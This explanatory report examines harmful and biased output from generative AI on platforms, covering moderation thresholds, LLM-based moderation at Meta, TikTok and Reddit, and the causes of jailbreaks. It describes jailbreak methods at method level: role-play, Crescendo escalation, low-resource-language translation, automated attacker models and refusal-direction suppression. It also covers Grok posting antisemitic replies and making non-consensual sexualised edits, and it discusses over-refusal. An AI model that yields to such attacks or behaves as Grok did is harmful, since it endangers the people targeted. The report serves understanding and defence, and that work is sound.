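# Harmful and Biased Output from Generative AI on Online Platforms: Adversarial Prompting, Moderation Bias, Red Teaming and Safeguards

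## What generative models do on platforms

A generative model is a computer model that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Online platforms use these models to make things for users, such as chatbot answers and pictures, and to help with moderation. Moderation is the work of deciding whether a post stays up, reaches fewer people or comes down under the platform's written rules, called its content policy. Large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do both jobs. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 372 studies of language models and harmful content, and more of those studies treated the models as a protection against harm than as a source of it.

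The support assistant that Meta announced for Facebook and Instagram in March 2026 is an everyday example of the producing role. It answers users' questions about their accounts and can carry out some requests itself, such as resetting a password (Meta, 2026). Reddit provides an example of the judging role. Volunteer moderators run each community and write its rules, which an older tool, Automod, enforces by matching words and patterns. Its intended successor for that job, Rules Hub, uses a language model to assess whether a post or comment goes against the intent of a plain-language rule, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026).

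### The path of a request

Suppose a user opens an image generator built into a social network and asks for a picture of a well-known politician in handcuffs. The model receives this request after a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and might rule out fake news photographs of real people. Many products also check the input, either against a list of banned words or with a guard model, a separate model that classifies a prompt, an answer or a post as allowed or not. If the check blocks the request, the user gets an error notice and the generator never runs.

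When a request gets through, the generator's response depends on its safety training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline or limit harmful requests. An answer that declines is called a refusal. Because refusals come from a learned tendency and not a written list of every case, the model can fail to refuse a harmful request in unfamiliar wording. Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the model declines a harmless request, such as one for a cartoon that the rules permit.

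An output check then examines the finished item, because an innocent request can still produce a forbidden picture. Some guard models check both requests and outputs. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, returns three yes-or-no verdicts on whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal (Chance and Chang, 2026, *Policy Over Purpose*).

Products differ in how many of these stages they have. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) distinguished limits built into a model, filters added to it and restrictions on use, such as OpenAI's threat to suspend the accounts of people who generate malware or violent content. The image generator Midjourney had relied partly on a crude filter that blocked prompts containing any of a list of anatomical terms, including "cervix". A company that builds on another's model can add its own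 safeguards, as Snapchat did for its My AI chatbot. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, combines automated filters and human review with limits inside its models, according to terms collected by ConductAtlas.

Once the user publishes the picture, ordinary moderation applies. The platform may not know that a model made it, particularly if the generator belongs to another company. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with California's attorney general, describes a partial remedy. TikTok reads Content Credentials, metadata that records where an image or video came from, to label AI-generated content from other services that attach them.

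### The path of a post

TikTok runs automated checks on an uploaded video's images, audio, title, description and keywords before anyone can watch it. If the checks find nothing, the video goes live. If they find a violation with high confidence, the system removes the video automatically, which TikTok reserves for the most clear-cut violations, such as those involving nudity and youth safety. If a video is flagged with less confidence, a human moderator decides whether to remove it or let it appear. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)* describes the same split between automatic removal and human review.

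TikTok detects known images of child sexual abuse by comparing uploads with lists of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images that child-protection organisations have already identified. This comparison doesn't require judging what an image means.

TikTok may review a published video again if a user reports it, or if it gets so many views that the system sends it to a moderator as a precaution. Instead of removing a video, TikTok can leave it up but exclude it from the For You feed, its stream of recommended videos, so that far fewer people see it. The person who posted the video can appeal either decision, and human moderators decide the appeal. In 2024, over 96% of the content that TikTok's automation removed came down before anyone had viewed it.

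### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Many moderation models return a score, and "high confidence" means that the score exceeds a threshold the operator has chosen for taking action. A system with TikTok's three outcomes needs at least two thresholds, one for sending content to a human reviewer and a higher one for removing it automatically. Outsiders seldom know what these thresholds are. For instance, OpenAI's moderation model returns a score for each category of harm, and Chance and Chang point out that the categories are public but the decision boundary is not.

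Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless posts but misses more harmful ones. The table shows the four possible results for an invented batch of 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules.

| | The system removes the post | The system leaves the post up |
|---|---|---|
| The rules allow it (99,000 posts) | False positive (over-moderation): 90 | Correct: 98,910 |
| The rules forbid it (1,000 posts) | Correct: 810 | False negative (under-moderation): 190 |

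The false positive rate is the share of harmless items the system wrongly flags, here 90 out of 99,000, or about 0.09%. The false negative rate is the share of violating items it misses, here 190 out of 1,000, or 19%. The same rates can be calculated for a generator's safeguards, where over-refusals are false positives and harmful answers the safeguards fail to block are false negatives.

Platforms tend to publish a different measure. Meta reports precision, the share of its removals that were correct, which in the table is 810 out of 900, or 90%. The 90 mistakes look negligible as a false positive rate but considerable as one removal in ten. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted and that about one in ten of its removals was an error. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92%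 on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

That looks like progress from December 2024, when between one and two in ten enforcement actions may have been mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). But in January 2025 Meta focused its automated systems on the most serious violations and began to wait for user reports on lesser ones. A platform that stops acting on doubtful cases will raise its precision even if its models get no better, and precision does not measure the violations it missed. The averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

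### From word lists to language models

The earliest automated moderation compared posts with lists of forbidden words. Such lists are inexpensive and anyone can inspect them, but they flag medical terms as well as obscenities and miss insults that avoid the listed words. Platforms still use them as one component among many, and TikTok uses keyword lists as a foundation for its text checks.

Trained classifiers came next, from around 2016, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). To make one, people label many examples as acceptable or not, and a program learns which features of the text go with each label. The best-known is Perspective API, an online service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back scores for qualities such as toxicity. In June 2017, The New York Times announced that the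 tool would let it extend comments to most of its articles by the end of the year, and by 2021 Perspective was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Researchers also adopted it as a standard measure of toxicity in text, including text that generative models produce.

Perspective's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The announcement offers no direct help with migration and attributes the decision to advances in AI and weaker demand for a standalone tool. Users will have to find a substitute, and researchers will lose the measure used in years of published results.

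Language models are likely to replace older classifiers in content moderation. Some are guard models with a fixed set of categories, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, which has 14. Others are general-purpose models that receive the content policy in their prompt. With these, an operator can add a rule by writing a sentence, whereas a classifier would need new examples and retraining. But no written policy anticipates every case, and Chance and Chang observe that the model has to resolve the unclear ones itself when it judges the content.

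### Which platforms moderate with language models

*Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, April 2024) concluded from informal tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 that language models were not ready to moderate at scale. Meta began using them within a year, announcing in January 2025 that they would give a second opinion on some content. Later that year, Meta said it was also using them to remove posts from human review queues when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rule (quoted in Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*).

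In March 2026 Meta expanded its plans, saying that over the next few years it would hand more enforcement to advanced AI systems and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirms that the new tools use large language models. They are meant to detect violations including scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. Meta reported that in early tests the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and found twice as much violating sexual solicitation as its reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also expects the systems to cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. Its earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

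Meta made these measurements itself and gives no sample sizes, and a system that catches twice as much as human reviewers could still miss a great deal. Some evidence from live use supports them, though. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits language models with the drop. People still make the final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a new system must outperform the existing one in all of the company's tests before each switch to "AI-first" enforcement.

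TikTok is more tentative in its April 2026 filing, where it says it is only starting to use language models for moderation. In one narrow and sensible use, a model that handles video as well as text extracts the factual claims from a clip so that human moderators can assess them faster. TikTok had already emailed employees in August 2025 about planned cuts to moderation teams in London and Asia, naming improved language models among the reasons. The Financial Times obtained the email, and PYMNTS's *TikTok to Lay Off Content Moderators and Adopt AI-Powered Solutions* relayed the news.

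Reddit uses language models across its site to look for signs of coordinated fake behaviour from the moment someone creates an account, as the company explained in Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. It also uses them within communities through Rules Hub, which it tested in more than 700 communities before opening it to all new ones in August 2026. Moderators choose whether the tool sends a suspected violation to their queue, filters it or removes it automatically, and they can test a rule on old posts before turning it on. Reddit does not yet consider the tool ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026).

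### Three sources of harm

Zhang and colleagues divide the harmful output of language models into output that users elicit deliberately and output that occurs unintentionally. For platforms, it helps to distinguish a third case, in which the product lacks adequate limits.

A hostile user tries to get around a model's existing rules by writing an adversarial prompt, a request designed to obtain output that those rules forbid. An adversarial prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which it obtains output judged harmful.

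When a product has poor safeguards, users don't need to know how to jailbreak it, because a plain request is enough. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people when users asked for them. Other products are built for this purpose. "Nudify" apps create fake nude images of people without their consent, and Meta removed over 344,000 advertisements for them between November 2025 and January 2026. Better resistance to jailbreaks would not help in these cases. Somebody has to decide that the product should refuse such requests or should not be offered.

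A model can produce biased output without a hostile user or a missing rule. An image generator may draw nearly every doctor as a man. A moderation model may treat an insult against one group more seriously than an equivalent insult against another. Boicel found roughly this in GPT-4, where slurs against Black people set off warnings more readily than slurs against Asian people. Those tests were informal and the model is now old, but the problem persists. All eight of the newer moderation systems and general-purpose models that Chance and Chang audited did worst on slurs that Black communities have reclaimed as terms of pride or solidarity. Any one of these decisions might look like an ordinary mistake. Detecting the bias requires comparing many decisions across groups, which a test that counts successful attacks does not do.

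## Why adversarial prompts get past safety training

Safety training makes a model unlikely to give harmful answers, but the model can still give them. An adversarial prompt changes the wording or setting of a request until the harmful answer becomes likely again.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text, including chemistry textbooks, extremist forums and crime novels. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and rarely refuses anything.

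Developers first teach a model to refuse by training it to imitate example answers. Workers write good responses to many kinds of request, including refusals for the harmful ones. The big AI companies use "legions of workers" for this, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

No set of examples covers every request, so developers add a phase based on preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an influential version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People compare answers to the same request and rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to give each answer a score, r. The scores have to predict people's choices, using this formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

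1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that earn high scores. A model trained only on the score can drift into strange text that happens to please the reward model, so the method subtracts a penalty for moving away from the earlier version of the chatbot. For each answer, training tries to maximise

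r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Newer methods do without the separate reward model, or have an AI system compare the answers using written principles. They still work by making some answers more likely and others less so.

Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't delete the knowledge behind them, and the model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Suppose training cuts the chance of a harmful answer to one request from 60% to 0.1%. Someone who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal, but someone who asks thousands of times may eventually get the harmful answer, and rewording the request may change the probability considerably. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions,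 if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out, and longer prompts do so more reliably. The proof doesn't establish how hard it is to find such a prompt.

Experiments on models' internal activity give more direct evidence that safety training does not erase what the models know. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models whose internals researchers can inspect. In each one they found a single pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusals. When they suppressed it, the models answered harmful requests and lost little of their other ability. Models that never refuse have recently become more accessible and popular, WNYC reports, and anyone can download them.

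### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known account of why jailbreaks work, proposes two causes.

One explanation is called competing objectives. A chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can create a conflict by pairing a harmful request with instructions that a refusal would violate. If the training to follow instructions outweighs the training to avoid harm, the model answers.

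The other cause is mismatched generalisation, which arises because pretraining includes many languages, formats and styles of writing, whereas safety training uses a much smaller set of examples, mostly in ordinary prose. A model can therefore understand and answer a request in a form that its safety training didn't cover, without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues built attacks on both ideas and tried them on 32 harmful requests taken from those OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own testing. For every request, at least one attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least one against Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from some encoded requests because it couldn't decode them, so GPT-4's greater ability had created a new weakness. Claude v1.3 refused well-known role-play prompts, which suggests that Anthropic had trained against them, but other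 simple attacks still worked. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem, and that a safeguard needs to be about as capable as the model it protects.

This evidence is about behaviour. The attacks the theory suggested did work, but many drew on both causes, and a successful attack is easy to assign to one cause or the other after the fact. The theory is more useful for predicting where a model will be weak than for explaining any single failure.

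### The first few tokens of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the probabilities that a base model and its safety-trained version gave to each successive token. The two models differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that, so safety training had mostly changed how the model began its answers.

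Two experiments supported this reading. When the researchers made base models start their answers with the opening words of a refusal, the models became nearly as safe as their safety-trained counterparts, because a text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. When they made Meta's Llama 2 chat model start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it completed the answer more than 40% of the time. This helps explain why attacks that exploit competing objectives are so effective, since an attacker who can influence the opening of an answer may meet no resistance later.

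As a remedy, the same researchers trained the model on answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal, and the success rate of the five-token attack fell below 5%. So the shallowness came from how developers had trained these models, and different training could reduce it.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a method that teaches these models the text of their safety rules and trains them to reason about the rules before replying. Models trained this way resisted jailbreaks better and also refused fewer harmless requests. Their decision to refuse no longer has to depend on the opening tokens of the answer.

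But attackers can also exploit the extra reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that a long stretch of harmless reasoning before a harmful request weakened the internal signals associated with refusal. They reported attack success rates above 90% on reasoning models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The later work supports the broad claim from 2023 that a prompt can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. It revises the claim about the first few tokens, which describes a common flaw in the training of that period rather than a fixed property of language models.

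### Four families of attack

The most common attacks give the model a false context. Whether a model should answer often depends on who is asking and why, and the model has only the user's word for both. A question about poisons might come from a novelist, a nurse or someone planning to poison a person. Misuse is possible because generative AI cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). In role-play, a version of the same attack, the user asks the model to play a character who has no rules, so staying in character conflicts with refusing. Developers have trained models to resist the most famous of these prompts, "Do Anything Now", but GAO notes that role-play can still succeed, particularly when combined with other techniques.

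Gradual escalation spreads a harmful request over several turns. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) of Microsoft named one form of it Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That: The Crescendo Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak Attack*. The conversation starts on a harmless subject, and each message asks for a little more than the last, often by referring to what the model has just written. No single message looks like a forbidden request, so a safeguard that checks messages one at a time may miss the attack. The model's earlier answers also become part of the text it is continuing, and the next small step is consistent with them.

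Attackers can exploit gaps in safety training by using unusual encodings and languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could choose among these languages got a harmful answer to 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% for the English originals. The model tested dates from 2023, and developers have since widened their safety training, but a model still has to learn to refuse in each new language or format it learns. A guard model won't help if it can't read the disguised text, and with image generators there are further ways to disguise a request.

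In the fourth family, another model searches for prompts that work. It rewrites a harmful request, reads the target's reply, rates how close it came to complying and tries again. The method works because safety training leaves gaps that are hard to predict but easy to search for. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues (2023) used a model to write role-play prompts. The researchers told Scientific American that having an AI devise the attacks could make the process 25 times faster. Prompts that worked on GPT-4 also worked on Claude 2 and on Vicuna, an open model, which suggested that the weakness came from the general design of chatbots and not from one company's code.

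Reasoning models can now jailbreak other models with little human help. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models instructions and left them to converse with nine target models. Across all pairings combined, the attacking models obtained harmful answers to about 97% of the test requests. Some targets were far more resistant than others, however, and such totals depend heavily on how researchers count a success.

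### Government tests of four chatbots

Most of these results come from researchers using sets of test requests. In spring 2026, GAO came closer to what a malicious user would do by covertly testing the four most-used generative AI services: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is dated October 16 and became public on November 18.

The investigators consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two services to each and identified the services only by letter, so readers can't tell which company's product did what. All four services produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. GAO verified the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and also asked the experts which parts it could safely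 check. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that one of those experts commanded a big-city fire department's bomb squad.

Every service refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got around these measures each time with what GAO calls common techniques. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of safety when the user can try again. Real users can get around suspensions too. OpenAI banned the person who later carried out the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but the attacker opened a second account, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

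GAO tested each service only once, as ABC News points out, so its results show that the safeguards could fail but can't be used to estimate an attack success rate or rank the four services. GAO also cautions that the time needed could vary with the user's experience, so the results may not hold for an inexperienced attacker. The information itself was not new, but according to the GAO summary, the services assembled viable plans within hours, when the work might otherwise have taken weeks or months. That speed helps an attacker, although GAO did not measure the advantage by giving a second team the same task with only a search engine. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

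### "Killer Apps" and "Safety Not Found"

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, has tested whether chatbots protect children and refuse to help with violence. Its report "Killer Apps", produced with CNN and published in March 2026, covered ten chatbots. In November and December 2025, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues.

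The conversations described in Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* used no jailbreak. Two messages suggested that the user was thinking about violence, and two more asked for practical help. Some of the final questions would have been harmless on their own, so the test was whether a chatbot would connect them with the earlier messages. Most of the chatbots still helped, even though the user's purpose came first instead of being hidden until late in the conversation, as it is in a crescendo attack.

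On average, they gave usable assistance in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. The differences between products were large:

| Chatbot | Result in "Killer Apps" |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% |
| ChatGPT | Helped in 61% |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half |
| Claude | Refused in 49 of 72 (68%) and discouraged violence in 76% |

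Gizmodo describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT. If so, much of the difference between the two probably came from Snapchat's own instructions and filters. Character.AI failed in a different way. One of its characters encouraged violence, and the filter caught the message and displayed a notice only after the user had seen the text.

OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model to detect and refuse violent content better, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Google replied that the researchers had tested an older model. It told AFP that its current model responded appropriately to the vast majority of the same prompts and gave nothing "actionable" beyond what a library or the open web offers. That defence is somewhat convincing for the questions that were harmless in isolation, but less so for advice on weapons to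 a user who had just expressed hatred of the intended victims. The study was also small, with 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot, so ChatGPT's 61% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points even if every response counts as independent. Sampling error of that size is too small to explain the gap between Perplexity and Claude.

CCDH's "Safety Not Found", from November 2026, used simulated child users to test the protections that OpenAI had promised for children. It rated 41% of ChatGPT's responses to ordinary requests harmful, and 82% when the testers added simple bypass techniques, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The harmful responses included advice on self-harm.

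If those figures are right, half of the failures needed no attack, and better resistance to jailbreaks could at most have brought the rate back down to 41%. The figures call for some caution because Newsroom America's account gives neither the number of responses nor a reply from OpenAI, and because CCDH judged the answers itself and says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. They also can't show a trend. PBS reported that CCDH had classified more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to similar inquiries as dangerous in August 2025, but a change in the questions could easily account for the difference.

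The family-advice group Common Sense Media reached a similar overall judgement with a larger test. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from its Youth AI Safety Institute, used more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a mode for teenagers in August 2026. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but others failed, and some got worse in the new mode. Both organisations found that parents almost never received alerts. Common Sense Media's testers triggered two alerts in 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which adds that OpenAI disputed the findings.

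### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

The operator of a model can also weaken its refusals, sometimes without meaning to. Users on X can tag Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, and its account replies in public. On July 8, 2025, the account posted a series of antisemitic replies in which it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text.

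People first suspected the system prompt, which xAI publishes. A few days earlier, the company had added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed the instruction as the scandal grew. Musk put more of the blame on users, writing on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

xAI's fuller explanation, which the company posted on X on July 12, connected the two. A software update had brought old instructions back into use for about 16 hours. Among other things, they told Grok to be blunt without fear of offending people, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to be engaging. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experiment. In its account, they led Grok to put agreement with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, ahead of its own rules.

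This is a case of competing objectives, and the company supplied the one that conflicted with safety training. Users could bait the account into antisemitic replies, but because it was instructed to match the tone of a thread, any hateful thread could act as an adversarial prompt, whether or not anyone intended it.

xAI also maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is only partly convincing. The instructions explain why the posts began when they did and stopped when xAI removed the old code. But none of the lines that xAI identified asked for praise of Hitler, and a model with firmer safety training might have been blunt and engaging without it.

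## Image generators built into platforms, and the Grok case

A chatbot that generates images shares the weaknesses of one that writes text and has some of its own. A check on the text prompt can miss what the image will show. Many products also let users upload and alter photographs, and the people in them may not know.

### Checks on words, photos and pictures

Many image generators begin with random noise and turn it into a picture in small steps. At each step, the generator uses a numerical summary of the request to make the picture more like training images with similar captions. In a chatbot, a language model often expands the user's request into a longer description before the generator starts.

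The first check is applied to the text of the request. A word list or a guard model can block the request before the operator uses computing power to generate a picture, but it can assess only the wording. In 2023, researchers at Johns Hopkins University used adversarial prompts to get sexual and violent pictures past the filters of two early generators, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, according to the OECD's *Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content* (2023). Their program replaced blocked words with nonsense words until it found some that the filter allowed and the generator still associated with the forbidden subject. Those products are old, but the same weakness remains wherever the filter and the generator are separate models, because the two interpret text slightly differently.

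Developers can also limit the generator itself by leaving sexual or gory images out of its training data, or by giving safety training to the language model that passes requests to it. Leaving images out makes the generator worse at medical illustrations and classical nudes. It also isn't a complete remedy, because generators can combine subjects that never appeared together in training. A generator that has learned what children look like and what naked adults look like may be able to merge the two, even if its developer removed every abusive image of a child. The law restricts how developers may test for this.

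Another check examines the finished picture before the user sees it. This can catch a forbidden picture generated from an innocent prompt, but only in the categories its developers thought of. The filter that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 checked for sexual content but not violence.

When a user edits a photo, the operator can also check the upload. Software can compare it with known abuse images, estimate whether the person is a child or recognise a celebrity. But most misused photos are innocent. An adult's holiday snapshot would pass all of these checks, and the harm comes from the edit the user requests. The operator therefore has to assess the photo and the request together.

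### Mindgard's test of ChatGPT

No request describes every detail of a picture, so the generator fills in the rest with whatever usually went with those words in its training data. This is also how stereotypes get into its pictures. A scene can look forbidden even when the request names nothing forbidden. For example, red paint on a floor looks much like blood.

In June 2026 the BBC reported that ChatGPT, then running the model GPT-5.4, had produced gory and sexualised pictures from a prompt that didn't specify a subject. One picture suggested sexual violence against a young woman. The prompt came from researchers at Mindgard, a British company that AI developers can hire for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The researchers had slightly altered a prompt that people had been sharing for its funny results. The BBC, whose report MyJoyOnline republished, saw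 some of the images and withheld the prompt.

Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that the model had chosen this material "of its own volition". Jim Nightingale, the researcher who found the problem, gave the more plausible explanation that the pictures reflect the model's training images. The prompts contained almost nothing for a filter to flag, so blocking the pictures depended on the check of the finished image, which failed at least for those that reached the researchers.

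Mindgard told OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. It believes OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the researchers easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added safeguards against "this type of prompt", but Mindgard found that further small changes still produced disturbing pictures. OpenAI also said it has several layers of image protection, combines automated systems with human review and tries to block uploads that violate its rules. Those rules already prohibited sexual violence, and its guidance for the model ruled out extreme gore except in contexts such as news, science and art, so the failure was in enforcement rather than policy.

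The test shows that the prompt could produce such pictures, but not how often it did. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it gains from striking results. A month later it found that the same approach worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Grok refused when Axios tried it, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) did not respond. The company may have fixed the weakness by then, or the prompt may have worked only some of the time.

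### Consent to an edited photo

The adults in Mindgard's violent pictures were invented, but Mindgard had previously found that ChatGPT could be tricked into making fake nude images of real people by swapping in their faces. OpenAI said it had fixed this, but the researchers showed the BBC a new image they had made another way.

No classifier can tell from a picture of a real person whether that person consented to it. For example, a user might upload a full-length photo and ask to see the person in swimwear. This is reasonable if the user is in the photo and is thinking of buying a swimsuit, but abusive if a pupil does it to a classmate. The photo, the request and the result could be the same in both cases.

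An operator could ask users to confirm that they have permission, but that only deters honest people. It could require the face in the photo to match a verified account holder, but it would then have to collect sensitive data about faces. Or it could refuse to make any real person's clothing more revealing. This last rule is the easiest to enforce, but it also blocks legitimate requests from swimwear shops and people editing their own pictures. X eventually announced a rule of this kind for Grok, after the lack of one led to a scandal.

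### Undressing requests on X

Grok gained image generation in August 2024. By May 2025, two months before Grok's X account made antisemitic posts, users were asking it to remove women's clothes in photos, and it was replying with pictures of the women in bikinis or lingerie. xAI later marketed a "spicy" mode for its Imagine generator. Vergnolle (2026) cites this mode, among other examples, in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* to argue that the company sought edgier material without regard for the consequences.

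The requests became a craze in late December 2025, around the time X introduced a feature for editing images with Grok. According to an AFP story on SpaceDaily, a few plain words asking Grok to put a woman in a bikini or remove her clothes were enough, so users didn't need a jailbreak. Some users asked for sexual poses, and others for blood and bruises. On January 2, 2026, Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to put women in bikinis.

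On most services, a user who makes a harmful picture still has to publish it, and the platform can check it then. With Grok, a user could reply to a photo posted by a woman they didn't know, tag the chatbot and give an instruction, and Grok's account would itself post the altered picture in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it.

X responded that it removes illegal content, and that people who prompt Grok to make it will face the same consequences as people who upload it. This response puts the responsibility on users, and would be stronger if those users had bypassed a working safeguard. xAI sent journalists an automated reply reading "Legacy Media Lies".

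The companies then restricted the feature in stages, and each stage left other ways to make the pictures.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Grok's account on X made images only for paying subscribers | Anyone could use X's "Edit image" feature or Grok's own website and app |
| January 14 | X announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing | Verified users of X, and users of Grok's website and app, could still make such edits later that month |
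| March 19 | xAI limited the Imagine generator on its website and app to paying subscribers | Subscribers kept access, and in June Wired found that Grok still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women |

Two of these steps only changed who could use the tool. A subscription requirement reduces the number of pictures and gives the company payment details that could help trace an offender, but it doesn't stop a subscriber from undressing a stranger in a photo. The January 14 rule limited the pictures themselves, and X said it applied to everyone, "including paid subscribers", as quoted in PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. The standalone app reportedly continued to undress people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. This suggests that the companies applied the limit to particular products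 rather than building it into the model that all the products used.

Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, according to a Washington Post report based on internal documents and cited by Vergnolle. By the last quarter of that year, the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. One lawsuit alleges that xAI left out industry-standard safeguards, and another accuses it of training on child sexual abuse material. Courts have not established either claim.

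### How many images Grok made

The most widely quoted numbers come from CCDH, the group behind "Killer Apps". It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X over 11 days from December 29, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). CCDH counted 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, according to a table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and 101 as sexualised images of people who appeared to be children.

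The 20,000 sampled images came from a total of 4.62 million, so each represents about 231 images. Multiplying the counts in the sample by 231 gives the published totals of about 3 million sexualised images and 23,000 of children. Engadget expresses these totals as 190 sexualised images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds.

A different random sample would have given slightly different counts. For a share p in a sample of n images, the usual 95% margin of error is

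1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

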